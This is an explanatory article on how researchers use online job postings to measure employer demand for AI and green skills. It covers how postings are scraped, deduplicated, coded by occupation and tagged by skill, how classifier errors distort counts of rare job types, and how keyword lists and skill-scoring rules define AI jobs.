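# Using online job postings to measure demand for AI and green jobs

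## What does an online job posting measure?

An online job posting is an advertisement for a job on a job board, a company's own website or an aggregator (a site that gathers advertisements from other sites). Employers write postings to recruit people, but researchers, statistical offices and data companies also copy them by the million, sort them by occupation, place and skill, and count them to see which workers employers want and how fast that demand is growing. Much of this counting concerns artificial intelligence (AI) and green work, which official statistics barely separate from other work. An AI posting is usually one that mentions at least one skill or keyword on a list of AI terms. A green posting advertises work that serves environmental aims, such as cutting emissions or treating waste.

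In the United States, the Help Wanted Index tracked newspaper job advertisements until an online series replaced it (Turrell, Speigner and colleagues, 2022, *Transforming Naturally Occurring Text Data into Economic Statistics*). Consistent US figures from official surveys of employers start only in 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Measuring Job Openings in the U.S. Labor Market*, and British ones in 2001. Web scraping, in which software copies text from websites, then let analysts study what employers asked for as well as how often they advertised.

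### One advertisement, four electricians

Postings, vacancies, hires, filled jobs and labour demand are five different quantities, but people often confuse them. For example, an electrical contractor employs 20 electricians and could use 24 at the wages it pays. In March it writes one advertisement for four electricians and places it on three job sites. In April two people accept and start work. Nobody leaves, the contractor keeps looking for two more, and the advertisement stays up.

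| Quantity | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Postings open at month's end, each site counted separately | 3 | 3 |
| Postings open at month's end, without duplicates | 1 | 1 |
| Vacancies at month's end | 4 | 2 |
| Hires during the month | 0 | 2 |
| Filled jobs at month's end | 20 | 22 |
| Labour demand | 24 | 24 |

An analyst counts three postings, or one after removing duplicates. The count is never four, and it does not change when the contractor makes its two hires. An employer may also post a job without having a vacancy. Eurostat (2023), the statistical office of the European Union, defines an online job advertisement as a sign of an employer's interest in recruiting, and notes that the motive may be a current vacancy, an exploration of the market or something else.

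A vacancy is an unfilled position for which an employer is actively recruiting. The definition in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey*, or JOLTS, has three conditions:

- a specific position exists and there is work for it;
- the job could start within 30 days;
- the employer is actively recruiting from outside the establishment.

A vacancy can meet the last condition without an online posting, because a help-wanted sign or a word to friends in the trade is enough. Jobs and Skills Australia's *TNV methodology* (2025) lists word of mouth and signs in shop windows as recruitment methods. Under the 30-day rule, the Bureau would count no openings if the contractor advertised in March for a project that begins in September. Turrell and colleagues point out that the UK's official survey has no such rule, so it would count four.

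A hire is an addition to the payroll. The Bureau's count of hires includes seasonal staff, rehired workers and people who return after a layoff of more than seven days, many of whom presumably never answered an advertisement. A filled job, which Eurostat calls an occupied post, is one that somebody currently holds.

Labour demand is the number of workers employers want at given wages. In the table it equals filled jobs plus vacancies, and it stays at 24 throughout. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) treats vacancies as a measure of unmet demand. The sum of filled jobs and vacancies is only an approximation of labour demand. If the contractor gave up recruiting, its vacancies would drop to zero even if it still wanted two more people. If electricians' wages rose, it might want only 22. Nobody observes labour demand directly,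 and postings are an indirect sign of it.

The gap between vacancies and demand affects a widely used statistic, the job vacancy rate. Eurostat calculates it as

vacancies ÷ (occupied posts + vacancies) × 100.

For the contractor this gives 4 ÷ 24, or 16.7%, in March and 2 ÷ 24, or 8.3%, in April. The rate halves because the contractor filled vacancies. The vacancy rate for a whole occupation can likewise fall even when the occupation is not in decline. In experimental Eurostat figures for the EU, the rate for software developers and analysts fell by 1.5 percentage points between 2019 and 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *EU labour shifts reveal rising job gaps in manufacturing*. Over the same years their share of all employees rose, according to Cyprus Mail's *Tech and science roles see drop in job vacancies manufacturing sees rise* (2026).

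### Stocks and flows

A stock is a count at one moment, such as the postings open today. A flow is a count over a period, such as the postings that appeared this month. In JOLTS, job openings are a stock, counted on the last business day of the month, and hires are a flow. Monthly flows can be added to get an annual total, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in *JOLTS Frequently Asked Questions*, but monthly stocks cannot. For example, adding the contractor's vacancies at the end of March and the end of April gives six, although the contractor never wanted more than four people.

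Postings usually reach the analyst as a flow, because each one has a date of publication. Turning them into a stock requires some idea of how long each stays open. Turrell and colleagues, who were then at the Bank of England, worked with about 15.2 million advertisements that appeared on the UK recruitment site Reed.co.uk between 2008 and 2016. Reed takes an advertisement down after six weeks, so they defined the stock as everything that had appeared in the previous six weeks. If F(d) is the number of advertisements that appeared on day d, the stock in month m is

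V(m) = V(m − 1) + Σ [F(d) − F(d − 42)],

where the sum runs over the days of the month. Each day the new advertisements enter the stock and those from 42 days earlier leave it.

This method treats a job as open for six weeks even if the employer filled it in one week. Records from JobCentre Plus, the UK's public employment service, give the method some support because the median vacancy across broad occupations lasted about five and a half weeks. But Turrell and colleagues also cite evidence from a US firm with technical vacancies, where the average posting lasted nine days. Where employers fill jobs quickly, the method overestimates the stock of vacancies and makes demand for those occupations look higher than it is.

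Eurostat's posting data include the first and last dates on which each advertisement was active, so researchers don't have to assume that every advertisement ran for a fixed period. But an advertisement may stay active for weeks after the employer has filled the job or abandoned the search.

### Occupation codes, skill taxonomies and the posting share

An occupation code identifies a category in an official classification of jobs. Broad categories divide into narrower ones, and each level adds a digit to the code. In ISCO-08, the international classification, group 7 is craft and related trades, 74 is electrical and electronic trades, 741 is electrical equipment installers and repairers, and 7411 is building electricians. The UK and the US each have their own classification, both called the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC). Once postings have codes, analysts can compare them with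 official figures on employment or unemployment in the same occupation.

A skill taxonomy is a standard list of skill names. Analysts match the wording of job advertisements to this list, so that "ML" and "machine learning" count as one skill. The taxonomy of Lightcast, a commercial supplier of posting data, has about 17,000 labels, according to the OECD's *Exploiting big data to measure skills needs for the green transition*. The European Union maintains a public taxonomy, ESCO.

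A taxonomy cannot identify a skill that the employer left out of the posting. The OECD gives the example of an advertisement for a plumber, which may ask for communication skills but omit pipe installation because every plumber can install pipes. The problem is probably smaller for AI than for green work in established trades, because AI skills are new enough that employers have reason to list them.

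The posting share is the number of AI or green postings divided by all postings in the same place and period. Suppose a region has 2,000 AI postings out of 100,000 in one year and 2,200 out of 88,000 in the next. The number of AI postings has grown by 10%, but their share has grown by 25%, from 2% to 2.5%, because other postings fell. Analysts like the share because it partly corrects for changes in the number of websites they collect postings from. However, it can rise in a slump even if no AI jobs are added.

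### What the official surveys count

The usual benchmarks for postings are three official sources. For JOLTS, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects figures each month from a sample of about 21,000 establishments, not from online listings. It put openings at 6.55 million at the end of December 2025, down from a peak of 12.3 million in March 2022. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks about 6,100 businesses a single question each month, which is how many vacancies they were trying to fill from outside the business on a specified date. Eurostat compiles quarterly figures from national statistical offices, most of which survey employers. These figures have no common reference date, as some countries use one day in the quarter and others a three-month average.

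None of these vacancy statistics can pick out AI or green jobs, because employers report only how many vacancies they have, not what the work involves. The Bureau of Labor Statistics collects no data by occupation in JOLTS. The ONS publishes its vacancies for 18 industry groups or by size of business. Eurostat breaks vacancies down by broad industry for every country, but by occupation only for countries that choose to provide those data. Much of the reason is the reporting burden on firms. Turrell and colleagues note that a UK firm now reports one number but would have to report up to 368, one for each detailed occupation code, and that many firms do not know the codes.

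Even a complete set of occupation codes would not be enough to identify green and AI jobs. According to the OECD, Australia's skills classification treats solar installers as a specialisation within the general occupation of electrician. The code alone cannot distinguish an electrician who installs solar panels from one who rewires offices. O'Kane argues in *Using Online Labor Market Data to Measure AI Impact* that AI raises the same difficulty because it cuts across industries and occupations. O'Kane, who was Lightcast's director of research, defines AI jobs by the skills that employers request, which requires the text of the advertisement.

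Statistical offices have begun to use postings to fill part of the gap. The ONS uses data from Textkernel, a commercial supplier, to publish estimates of labour demand by occupation code, which it labels official statistics in development. Eurostat's *Modernisation of Labour Market statistics on Businesses* (2026) sets out a plan to combine web advertisements with survey totals to derive vacancy rates by occupation and region.

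### Where the postings come from

Lightcast, formerly Burning Glass Technologies, supplies the data for much of the research. It scrapes employers' websites, job boards, government sources and other aggregators, often daily, and collects more than 30 million US postings a year. It extracts details from them including the employer, job title, skills, education, pay and location (O'Kane). The data are not public.

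Indeed is a job site with its own large collection of postings. The OECD calls it a job board, Turrell and colleagues call it an aggregator, and it has features of both. Companies that compile posting datasets also scrape sites such as Indeed, so the same advertisement for an electrician can appear in several datasets. Agreement between two datasets is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if their postings came from separate sources.

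The US National Labor Exchange (NLx) gets its postings directly from employers and from state job banks. The National Association of State Workforce Agencies offers researchers daily and historical data through its *NLx Research Hub*.

Europe's main public collection of online job postings belongs to Eurostat and Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training. Cedefop began with a pilot for seven countries in 2019, and Eurostat published the first experimental statistics from the data, on demand for information technology specialists, in 2023 (Cedefop and Eurostat, *Delivering evidence from online job advertisements*, 2025). Experts in each country listed job portals, and the Web Intelligence Hub, which houses the data, collects from those that ranked highest for quality, according to Eurostat's guide to the hub, *WIH*. Cedefop's public website, *Skills-OVATE*, presents results for 32 European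 countries. Cedefop advises using them alongside other sources such as household surveys.

Whether a site charges employers to advertise affects how likely its postings are to represent real vacancies. In 2019 Reed charged £150 plus tax per advertisement, and Turrell and colleagues think it unlikely that many employers would pay that for a job that does not exist. Leaving an advertisement up on a company's own website costs almost nothing, and scrapers collect these advertisements too.

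### Demand for AI skills and AI's effect on other jobs

A count of AI postings measures how often employers ask for AI skills, but not how AI affects demand for other workers. Suppose a bank advertises for one machine-learning engineer and stops advertising for ten clerks because its new software handles routine letters. The count of AI postings rises by one. Only an analyst who tracks clerical jobs would see the drop in clerk postings, and the text of the postings could not show that AI caused it. To study that effect, researchers have to grade occupations by how much of their work AI can do, compare postings or employment across the grades over time, and rule out other causes. This method makes little use of the wording that identifies AI postings.

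AI postings cover a wide range of jobs. O'Kane's proposed definition can include both a software engineer who builds a machine-learning model and a curriculum writer who uses ChatGPT to help with copy-editing. New terms in advertisements also do not necessarily mean new work. Turrell and colleagues found that mentions of "data scientist" in Reed's advertisements rose between 2011 and 2016. They could not tell from the count alone whether employers wanted more people, had added a fashionable term to existing jobs, or were advertising for data scientists instead of statisticians.

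## How are job advertisements turned into data?

Suppose the electrical contractor titles its advertisement "Senior electrician, solar: immediate start". It offers £20 to £24 an hour, describes the work in a few paragraphs and posts the text on three job sites. Before an analyst can count this advertisement, software has to reduce the three copies to one, extract the employer, place and pay, assign an occupation code and tag the skills, and it can make mistakes at each step.

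### Choosing sites and scraping them

Lightcast builds a separate program, or spider, for each site that it accepts as a valid source of jobs. The spiders regularly copy the postings, visiting the fastest-changing sites most often, according to the company's *Data Collection and Processing Methodology*. Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* puts the number of current and historical sources at more than 220,000. Most of them probably supply few advertisements. *Understanding Online Job Ads Data*, a Georgetown University study by Carnevale, Jayasundera and Repnikov (2014), found that 501 sources supplied 91% of the advertisements, although the company covered more than 15,000 sites at the time.

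The schedule on which spiders collect advertisements can create patterns unrelated to what employers do. Carnevale and colleagues point out that if a spider collects every two weeks, new advertisements will seem to spike every two weeks. A spike can also appear when a small site starts copying postings from a large job board.

Sites that sell advertisements directly to employers, such as Reed, already hold the records, so they don't need to scrape them. Turrell and colleagues add that these records contain fewer duplicates and may include details that job seekers do not see, such as the salary on offer.

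### Removing duplicates

The contractor's three copies should become one record. Lightcast's spiders first skip any advertisement they have already collected from the same site. The company then looks for advertisements on different sites with matching job titles, employers and locations. Lightcast says these two steps remove up to 80% of what it collects. A match counts as a duplicate only if it appears within 60 days of the first posting. If an employer posted the same advertisement every day for a year on different sites, Lightcast would count it six times.

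This rule can count too many jobs or too few. If a recruitment agency also advertises the contractor's job but withholds the firm's name, the employer fields will not match and the rule may count the job twice. About a fifth of the advertisements that Carnevale and colleagues studied had no employer name, and recruiters often conceal it so that applicants cannot bypass them. But if the contractor wins a second project in April and advertises for four more electricians under the same title, the rule drops the new advertisement because it falls within the 60 days. A quarter of postings on NLx, the US exchange, stay up for more than 90 days, according to *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, 2025). If an employer reposts such an advertisement after 60 days, it will appear to be a new job.

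Meisenbacher and colleagues also summarise a 2019 University of Virginia comparison of Burning Glass and NLx postings for the same region and period. Burning Glass had 24% more postings, but 29% of its postings were duplicates, against 6% in NLx. For every 100 NLx postings, that leaves 88 distinct advertisements in Burning Glass and 94 in NLx. Burning Glass (now Lightcast) may have improved its methods since then.

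### Extracting employer, place and pay

Advertisements have no standard layout, so software must find each detail in free text. A program that relies on a fixed list of phrases misses any phrase that isn't on the list. In an example from Carnevale and colleagues, a list includes "Bachelor of Science" but not "Bachelor of Nursing", so the program miscodes the education requirement in advertisements for nurses. Burning Glass also used the surrounding words, which helped it distinguish a job at a university from a degree requirement.

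Most vendors keep their extraction software secret, so outsiders cannot test it. The Job Ad Analysis Toolkit is an open alternative. Meisenbacher and colleagues built it at Loyola University Chicago and the Technical University of Munich, ran it on more than 155 million NLx advertisements and published the code and models. They could not release the training data because their agreement with NLx protects the text of individual advertisements.

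The employer's name is missing from the NLx data field in 38.7% of postings, although it often appears in the text. The toolkit extracts it with a language model, standardises variants such as "7-11 Inc." and "Seven-Eleven", and looks for the closest spelling in a commercial register of US businesses. The register then supplies the employer's industry. The toolkit accepts a match if the similarity score is above 0.8 out of 1, so it can match the wrong firm. For example, if the register did not list a contractor named Smith Electric, the toolkit could assign it the industry of Smith Electronics.

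A job's location is hard to determine when one advertisement covers several workplaces or the job is remote. Meisenbacher and colleagues give the example of a coffee chain's advertisement for a barista in Washington, D.C., that also names six other cities where the chain has cafés. A program that only searched for city names could assign the job to one of those cities, such as Philadelphia.

Job postings often omit pay. Fewer than 5% of NLx postings have a wage in the data field. By searching the text, the toolkit found pay in 10% to 13% of postings before 2022 and in 39.6% by May 2025, after several US states had passed laws requiring employers to disclose it. Stated wages can also be wrong. Turrell and colleagues found offers in Reed's data that were below the legal minimum or implausibly high.

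### Assigning an occupation code

Turrell and colleagues wrote an algorithm that assigns UK advertisements to three-digit occupation codes. For each code they joined the official description and all the known job titles into a single reference text. The titles came from ONS lists, one of which has about 30,000 entries. The algorithm then handles each advertisement in five steps:

1. **Clean the text.** It expands abbreviations, turns plurals into singulars and drops words from the title that do not occur in the ONS lists. It also deletes words such as "senior", "trainee" and "apprentice".
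2. **Look for an exact match.** If the contractor's title shrinks to "electrician", the job receives the code for that title and the process ends.
3. **Convert the text to numbers.** If there is no exact match, the algorithm gives a weight to each word, and to each phrase of two or three words, in the title, sector and description.
4. **Find the five closest codes.** It compares the advertisement's weights with those of every reference text by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two texts use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 when they share none.
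5. **Choose the closest title.** Among the known titles for those five codes, it picks the one whose spelling is nearest to the advertised title.

The weight in step 3 is

number of times the term appears × [1 + ln((1 + D) ÷ (1 + n))],

where D is the number of codes and n is the number of codes whose reference text contains the term. With 90 codes, the part in square brackets is about 4.8 for a term that occurs under only one code, and exactly 1 for a term that occurs under all of them. Distinctive words therefore count for more than common ones such as "work".

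The method has some built-in errors. It deletes the word "apprentice", so an apprentice electrician can receive the same code as a qualified one. It always assigns a code, even when the match is poor. Three-digit codes are also broad. Code 214, for example, covers ecologists, environmental engineers and landfill engineers.

Turrell and colleagues tested the algorithm in two ways. Volunteers coded 330 job titles by hand with an ONS tool, and the algorithm gave the same code for 76% of them. The team also sent 200,000 advertisements to the ONS, whose own software could confidently code only 34%. The algorithm gave the same code as the ONS software for 91% of those. The 91% probably overstates the algorithm's accuracy, since it covers only the advertisements that were easy enough for the ONS software to code. The 76% is in line with human performance, since trained coders agree with each other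 on only 70% to 80% of jobs at this level of detail.

The Job Ad Analysis Toolkit assigns each ad an occupation using only the job title. Its TitleMatch tool turns the title into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the nearest title in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. This works badly when one title covers several occupations. "Data analyst" fits nine O*NET occupations, including statisticians and data scientists, but Meisenbacher and colleagues report that TitleMatch codes every data analyst as a financial quantitative analyst. Such mistakes affect counts of AI jobs by occupation because many AI jobs involve data work.

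Meisenbacher and colleagues tested TitleMatch on forms in which US employers state a job title and an occupation code when they apply to hire foreign workers. The forms yielded 77,562 distinct pairs of title and code. The table shows how often TitleMatch gave the employer's code.

| How the test counts matches | 2-digit code | 4-digit code | 6-digit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair counts once | 62% | 49% | 32% |
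| Common pairs count for more | 72% | 62% | 47% |
| Common pairs count for more, and any code that employers used with the title is correct | 86% | 78% | 67% |

No tool could score 100% on the first two measures, because employers used an average of 20.8 different six-digit codes with the same title. Employers may also choose codes strategically, since the code affects the minimum wage they must pay a foreign worker. The test therefore understates TitleMatch's accuracy, but it also shows that a title alone is a poor guide to a detailed occupation. Workshift, a publication on education and work, reports that four public tools matched between 30% and 49% of the six-digit codes in a similar test on 65,645 pairs.

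Job descriptions can help resolve ambiguous titles. Lightcast's classifier uses both the title and the description, after removing company boilerplate and text about benefits, according to Lightcast's *Occupations Classification Methodology*. Lightcast also changes its coding from time to time. When it recoded its past US postings in 2024, it told clients to expect shifts between occupations (Lightcast's *Changes to O*NET-SOC 2019 classification on US job postings* (2024)).

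### Tagging skills

The simplest way to tag skills is to search postings for words on a list. The toolkit does this with O*NET's list of 21,841 tools and technologies. At first, "scale" and "range" produced many false matches, presumably from phrases such as "salary range". After the team removed such words, 98 of 100 tags in a random check were correct. A list also misses new products until someone adds them. For example, the standard list did not include ChatGPT. The lists that define AI and green postings can also produce false matches and miss new terms.

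Checking context can remove some false matches. When the toolkit finds the word "union", it uses the six words on either side to distinguish labour unions from credit unions.

Another of its tools, SkillMatch, compares meanings instead of exact words. A language model first picks out the sentences that describe skills. SkillMatch then compares each one with the skills in ESCO, the European taxonomy, and keeps only close matches. If the contractor's advertisement says "fit panels on pitched roofs", SkillMatch could match this to a skill in installing solar equipment, even though the wording differs.

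Precision is the share of a tool's tags that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. The F1 score combines them on a scale from 0 to 1. The model that picks out skill sentences scored 0.98 in training. The team then had three large language models label 20,000 sentences from other job postings, and the score fell to between 0.69 and 0.77 when measured against those labels. The training score was probably too high because the team had built the examples from sentences that were either very similar or very dissimilar to known skills, which left out many borderline cases. The language models' labels could also be wrong. When two people reviewed 170 sentences on which SkillMatch and the language models had disagreed, they agreed with each other only about 75% of the time.

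Meisenbacher and colleagues estimate that SkillMatch's two stages together have a precision of 86% and a recall of 58%, so it misses about four in ten of the skill statements it should find. The team accepted this because it had set a strict threshold to keep out false matches. A related tool that tags work tasks has similar results, with 85% precision and 56% recall. "Interview and hire applicants" was among the 15 tasks it found most often in advertisements for firefighters, probably because the advertisements described the applicant's own interview.

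### How accurate are vendors' data?

The most detailed public test of a vendor's fields is still the one by Carnevale and colleagues. Staff on a green jobs project in seven US states read a random sample of advertisements in full and compared them with the data that Burning Glass had extracted. Accuracy was above 80% for state, city, job title, skills and two-digit occupation. It was 85% for education, though only half of the advertisements stated an education requirement. It was 76% for broad industry and about 73% for six-digit occupation. Workshift's summary of the study gives 70% to 80% for the most reliable fields, which is a little too low.

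Errors accumulate when an analyst combines fields. If the detailed occupation is right in 73% of postings and the industry in 76%, and the errors are unrelated, both are right in only 55%.

These figures are more than a decade old, and vendors have changed their methods since. Workshift notes that vendors do not publicise their error rates. The toolkit's developers, who have a stake in open tools, helped write its article, but none of the Lightcast documents cited here gives an error rate either. The 2025 tests were of open software, so their results do not apply to commercial data.

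### Why small errors matter for rare categories

An error rate that barely affects the count of a common type of job can badly distort the count of a rare one. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 postings, or 2%, are for AI jobs, and that a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 1,800 AI postings and 980 others, or 2,780 in total. The measured share is then 2.78% instead of 2%, and only about 65% of the flagged postings are for AI jobs. The classifier is right about 98.8% of all postings, but a program that never flagged anything would be right about 98%, so high overall accuracy is little evidence that the count is correct.

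The same classifier performs very differently as the category becomes rarer:

| True share of postings | Share flagged | Flagged postings that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.8% | 96% |
| 2% | 2.78% | 65% |
| 0.2% | 1.18% | 15% |

The errors also distort measured growth. If the true share doubled from 2% to 4%, the flagged share would rise from 2.78% to 4.56%, an increase of only 64%.

If the error rates are known, an analyst can recover the true share. Let p be the true share, q the flagged share, s the proportion of AI postings that the classifier catches and f the proportion of other postings that it wrongly flags. Then

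q = s × p + f × (1 − p),

which rearranges to

p = (q − f) ÷ (s − f).

In the example, p = (0.0278 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.02, or 2%.

It is hard to estimate f precisely enough. Suppose a researcher checks 1,000 non-AI postings by hand and finds that the classifier wrongly flagged ten. The estimate of f is 1%, but with this sample size the true rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 1.8%. The corrected share of AI postings could then range from about 2.6% if f is 0.5% to 1.1% if f is 1.8%. The researcher also has to repeat the check from time to time, because f rises if more employers start to mention AI when describing the company instead of the job.

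Checking only the flagged postings takes less work, but it measures precision and not how many AI postings the classifier missed. Precision measured in one region may not hold in another, because the same classifier is less precise where AI jobs are rarer. Even a perfect correction to the total does not identify which 980 postings were wrongly flagged, so they remain in any analysis of the pay, employers or locations of AI jobs.

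## Which postings count as AI jobs?

Employers do not label their postings as AI jobs, so analysts need a rule for identifying them. A search for AI terms could count jobs that involve building AI, using it, or neither. A bank might advertise for an engineer to build a machine-learning model that predicts loan defaults, and a furniture retailer might want a marketing manager who can draft campaigns with ChatGPT. A restaurant's advertisement for a line cook might mention AI only because an AI assistant will text applicants to arrange interviews.

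Most researchers classify jobs by the work involved, not by the employer's industry. *Skills or Degree?* (Bone, Ehlinger and Stephany, 2024) calls this a bottom-up approach. A top-down approach would count everyone at an AI company, including the receptionist, and miss an AI engineer at a bank. Some studies combine the two. *Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?* (Cao, Hua and colleagues, 2025) searched LinkedIn profiles for terms related to generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) and also counted every role at companies that work only on generative AI, such as OpenAI.

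### Job titles

The simplest rule counts a posting if its title contains a term such as "AI", "machine learning" or "LLM" (large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT). This rule would count a bank's posting for a "machine learning engineer" but miss one for the same work titled "data scientist".

Searching for the letters "ai" also produces false matches, such as "first aid trainer". *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by having a language model score each job title from 0 to 100 under written instructions. AI terms count only as whole words, and "business intelligence" is excluded. Titles such as "data scientist" and "data analyst" count only if they also name AI or machine learning. This last rule excludes analysts who never work with AI, but it also misses the bank's data scientist.

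Missed jobs are the bigger problem, because employers rarely create job titles for new skills. *Prompt Engineer* (2025) searched LinkedIn postings from a single day, 7 April 2025, for that exact job title and concluded that employers were treating prompt writing as a skill within existing roles.

Lightcast's figures imply that a count of AI occupations misses more than nine in ten postings that ask for AI skills. *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs* (Hatton and Lowney) reports that AI occupations made up 0.3% of all job postings in the first quarter of 2026 and 7% of "AI adoption", which appears to mean all postings that ask for AI skills. The other 93% were for existing occupations in which employers now want AI skills. Together, the 0.3% and 7% figures imply that about 4% of all postings asked for AI skills (0.3 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 4.3).

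Hatton and Lowney make the same point about agentic AI, software that acts on its own. Employers posted more than 86,000 jobs that mentioned agentic skills in 2025, but a search of job titles would find very few of them. Most of the demand was for software developers, machine-learning engineers and other established occupations. Lightcast sells skills data, so it has a stake in this conclusion, but the LinkedIn search for prompt engineers supports it too.

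### Fixed lists of skills and keywords

Bone and colleagues identified AI jobs by skills instead of job titles. They used about 11 million UK postings from Lightcast, dated January 2018 to June 2024. Lightcast had already tagged each posting with skills, and its taxonomy has a subcategory for AI and machine learning, which then held 157 skills. Any posting with at least one of these counted as an AI job, whatever the industry. Under this rule, an engineer at a bank counts under any job title, as long as the advertisement names a listed skill. A marketing manager at a retailer also counts if the advertisement mentions ChatGPT and ChatGPT is on the list.

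Other researchers have used much shorter or much longer lists. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues used a short one in a 2022 study of US vacancies. *Pay and Beyond* (Castaneda, Bone and Stephany, 2026) applies a later, larger version of the same Lightcast subcategory to about ten million US postings. Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a list with ten clusters of skills, including a new one for agentic AI. *Building a Custom Taxonomy of AI Skills and Tasks* (Meisenbacher and Norlander, 2026) merges the lists from seven earlier sources and removes duplicates. The list from Hiring Lab, Indeed's research arm, ranges from deep learning to "vibe coding" (writing software by describing it to an AI). Researchers also search career histories this way, as in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026).

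| Who used the list | Entries | What they searched |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | 33 skills | US postings |
| Bone and colleagues | 157 skills | UK postings |
| *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* | 213 terms | Online career profiles |
| Castaneda and colleagues | 279 skills | US postings |
| Lightcast | More than 300 skills | Postings in many countries |
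| Meisenbacher and Norlander | 590 keywords | US postings |
| Hiring Lab | 591 keywords | US postings on Indeed |

These numbers are not directly comparable because a keyword is an exact string of letters, whereas a skill in Lightcast's taxonomy can cover several wordings. A much longer list may also find few extra postings. In the data Hiring Lab analysed, nearly 74% of the postings with an AI keyword contained the term "AI", and only 2% mentioned ChatGPT. Including "AI" as a keyword probably affects the count more than most other entries do. Long lists help find postings that mention new tools, but updating a list can distort measured growth.

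Even a good list produces false matches. Meisenbacher and Norlander give the example of "torch", which is both a machine-learning library and a welder's tool, so an advertisement for someone to cut steel with a torch would count as an AI posting. Matching whole words, as the study of career profiles did, prevents the "first aid" mistake but not this one.

Meisenbacher and Norlander dealt with the problem by scoring every sentence that contained a keyword. They turned each sentence and all 590 keywords into vectors and measured how close the sentence was in meaning to each keyword. A sentence's score is the average of its mean similarity to all the keywords and its highest similarity to any one of them. A sentence about welding may be close to "torch", but it should be far from "neural network" and most of the other keywords, which lowers its score.

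### One match or two?

A posting usually counts as an AI job if it lists at least one AI skill. This rule usefully captures jobs in which AI is a small part of the work, such as a marketing manager job, but one wrongly tagged skill can cause any posting to be counted as an AI job.

If one AI skill is enough for a posting to count as an AI job, the risk of counting a posting by mistake grows with the number of skills it lists. Suppose tagging software wrongly records an AI skill once in every 1,000 skills. A posting with five skills then has about a 0.5% chance of being counted by mistake, and one with 15 skills has about a 1.5% chance. Requiring two AI skills would reduce these chances to about 0.001% and 0.01%, if the errors were unrelated.

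In Bone and colleagues' data, AI postings listed 15 to 16 skills on average, compared with about five for all postings. AI jobs may really demand more skills, but some of the difference probably comes from the rule for identifying AI postings, since a posting that lists many skills is more likely to include one from the AI list.

Castaneda and colleagues studied whether AI postings advertise more benefits, such as remote work and parental leave, than other postings. They also checked whether the results changed when a posting needed two or three AI skills, rather than one, to count as an AI job. The estimated differences in benefits were similar under all three rules, though the stricter rules gave wider margins of error because fewer postings qualified. The number of AI postings may be more sensitive to the threshold than these differences are.

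Evidence from Meisenbacher and Norlander suggests that the number of AI jobs depends heavily on how many keyword matches a posting must have. Their keywords matched 5.58 million sentences in US postings from 2024 and 2025. When they kept only sentences from postings with at least three matches, 251,000 remained, or 4.5%. They wanted clear examples for a taxonomy of AI skills, so they could discard most of the matches. The same filter is too strict for counting AI jobs, because some of the discarded sentences presumably came from jobs that involve a little AI.

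A higher threshold can also remove the wrong postings. A threshold of two keywords would drop the marketing manager's advertisement, which mentions only ChatGPT, but would keep an advertisement for a receptionist that described the employer as "an AI-first company and a leader in machine learning".

### Scoring skills by the skills around them

Counting matches against a list treats every entry as equally good evidence. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) object in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* that preset lists are arbitrary, include workers with only a loose connection to AI, and miss new skills. They instead used the postings to measure how closely each skill is related to AI. Their data were more than 180 million US postings from Burning Glass, dated 2007 and 2010 to 2018, which listed about 15,000 different skills.

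The method starts from four core terms: artificial intelligence, machine learning, natural language processing (software that handles human language) and computer vision (software that interprets images). Each skill s then receives a score:

w(s) = postings that require s and also name a core term ÷ all postings that require s.

A skill's score is the share of postings requiring it that also mention a core term, either among the required skills or in the job title. TensorFlow, a software library for machine learning, scores 0.9. Data modelling scores 0.04 and Microsoft Office 0.003.

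A posting's score is the average over the n skills it requires:

W = [w(1) + w(2) + … + w(n)] ÷ n.

A posting counts as an AI job if W, the average score of the skills it requires, is above 0.1. If the bank's advertisement requires machine learning, TensorFlow, data modelling and Microsoft Office, machine learning scores 1 by definition because it is a core term. The other three skills score 0.9, 0.04 and 0.003. The average is (1 + 0.9 + 0.04 + 0.003) ÷ 4, or about 0.49, well above the threshold. In the real data, postings with the title "Artificial Intelligence Engineer" had an average score of 0.497.

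Babina and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.1 after inspecting postings by hand. They repeated their analysis with 0.05 and 0.15 and still found that firms that invested more in AI grew faster. As with the benefits study, this shows that a particular result holds when the threshold changes, but not that the count of AI jobs stays about the same.

The method's great advantage is that nobody has to add new tools to a list. Once employers start asking for a new library alongside machine learning, recalculating the scores picks it up. But averaging makes the result depend on how many other skills the employer lists. Suppose a posting requires one core AI skill and otherwise only skills that score as low as Microsoft Office. With ten skills in total, it scores 0.103 and counts as an AI job, but an eleventh skill lowers the score to 0.094 and it no longer counts. In a short posting, one wrong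 tag can be enough to make the job count. If software mistakenly tags the line cook's posting with "artificial intelligence" and the posting has only four other skills, it scores about 0.2 and counts as an AI job.

General technical skills can also push up the score, because employers often list them alongside AI skills. To check whether this affected the results, specialists sorted about 700 skills into those specific to AI and broader ones such as Python, a general-purpose programming language. Leaving out the broader skills made little difference.

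That check covered postings up to 2018, when few employers mentioned AI. The scores of ordinary skills will rise if employers start routinely asking for AI skills in office jobs. For example, if 12% of postings that required Microsoft Office also required AI skills, Office would score 0.12, and a posting that required only Office would count as an AI job. Anyone who applies the method to recent data would need to check whether 0.1 is still a sensible threshold.

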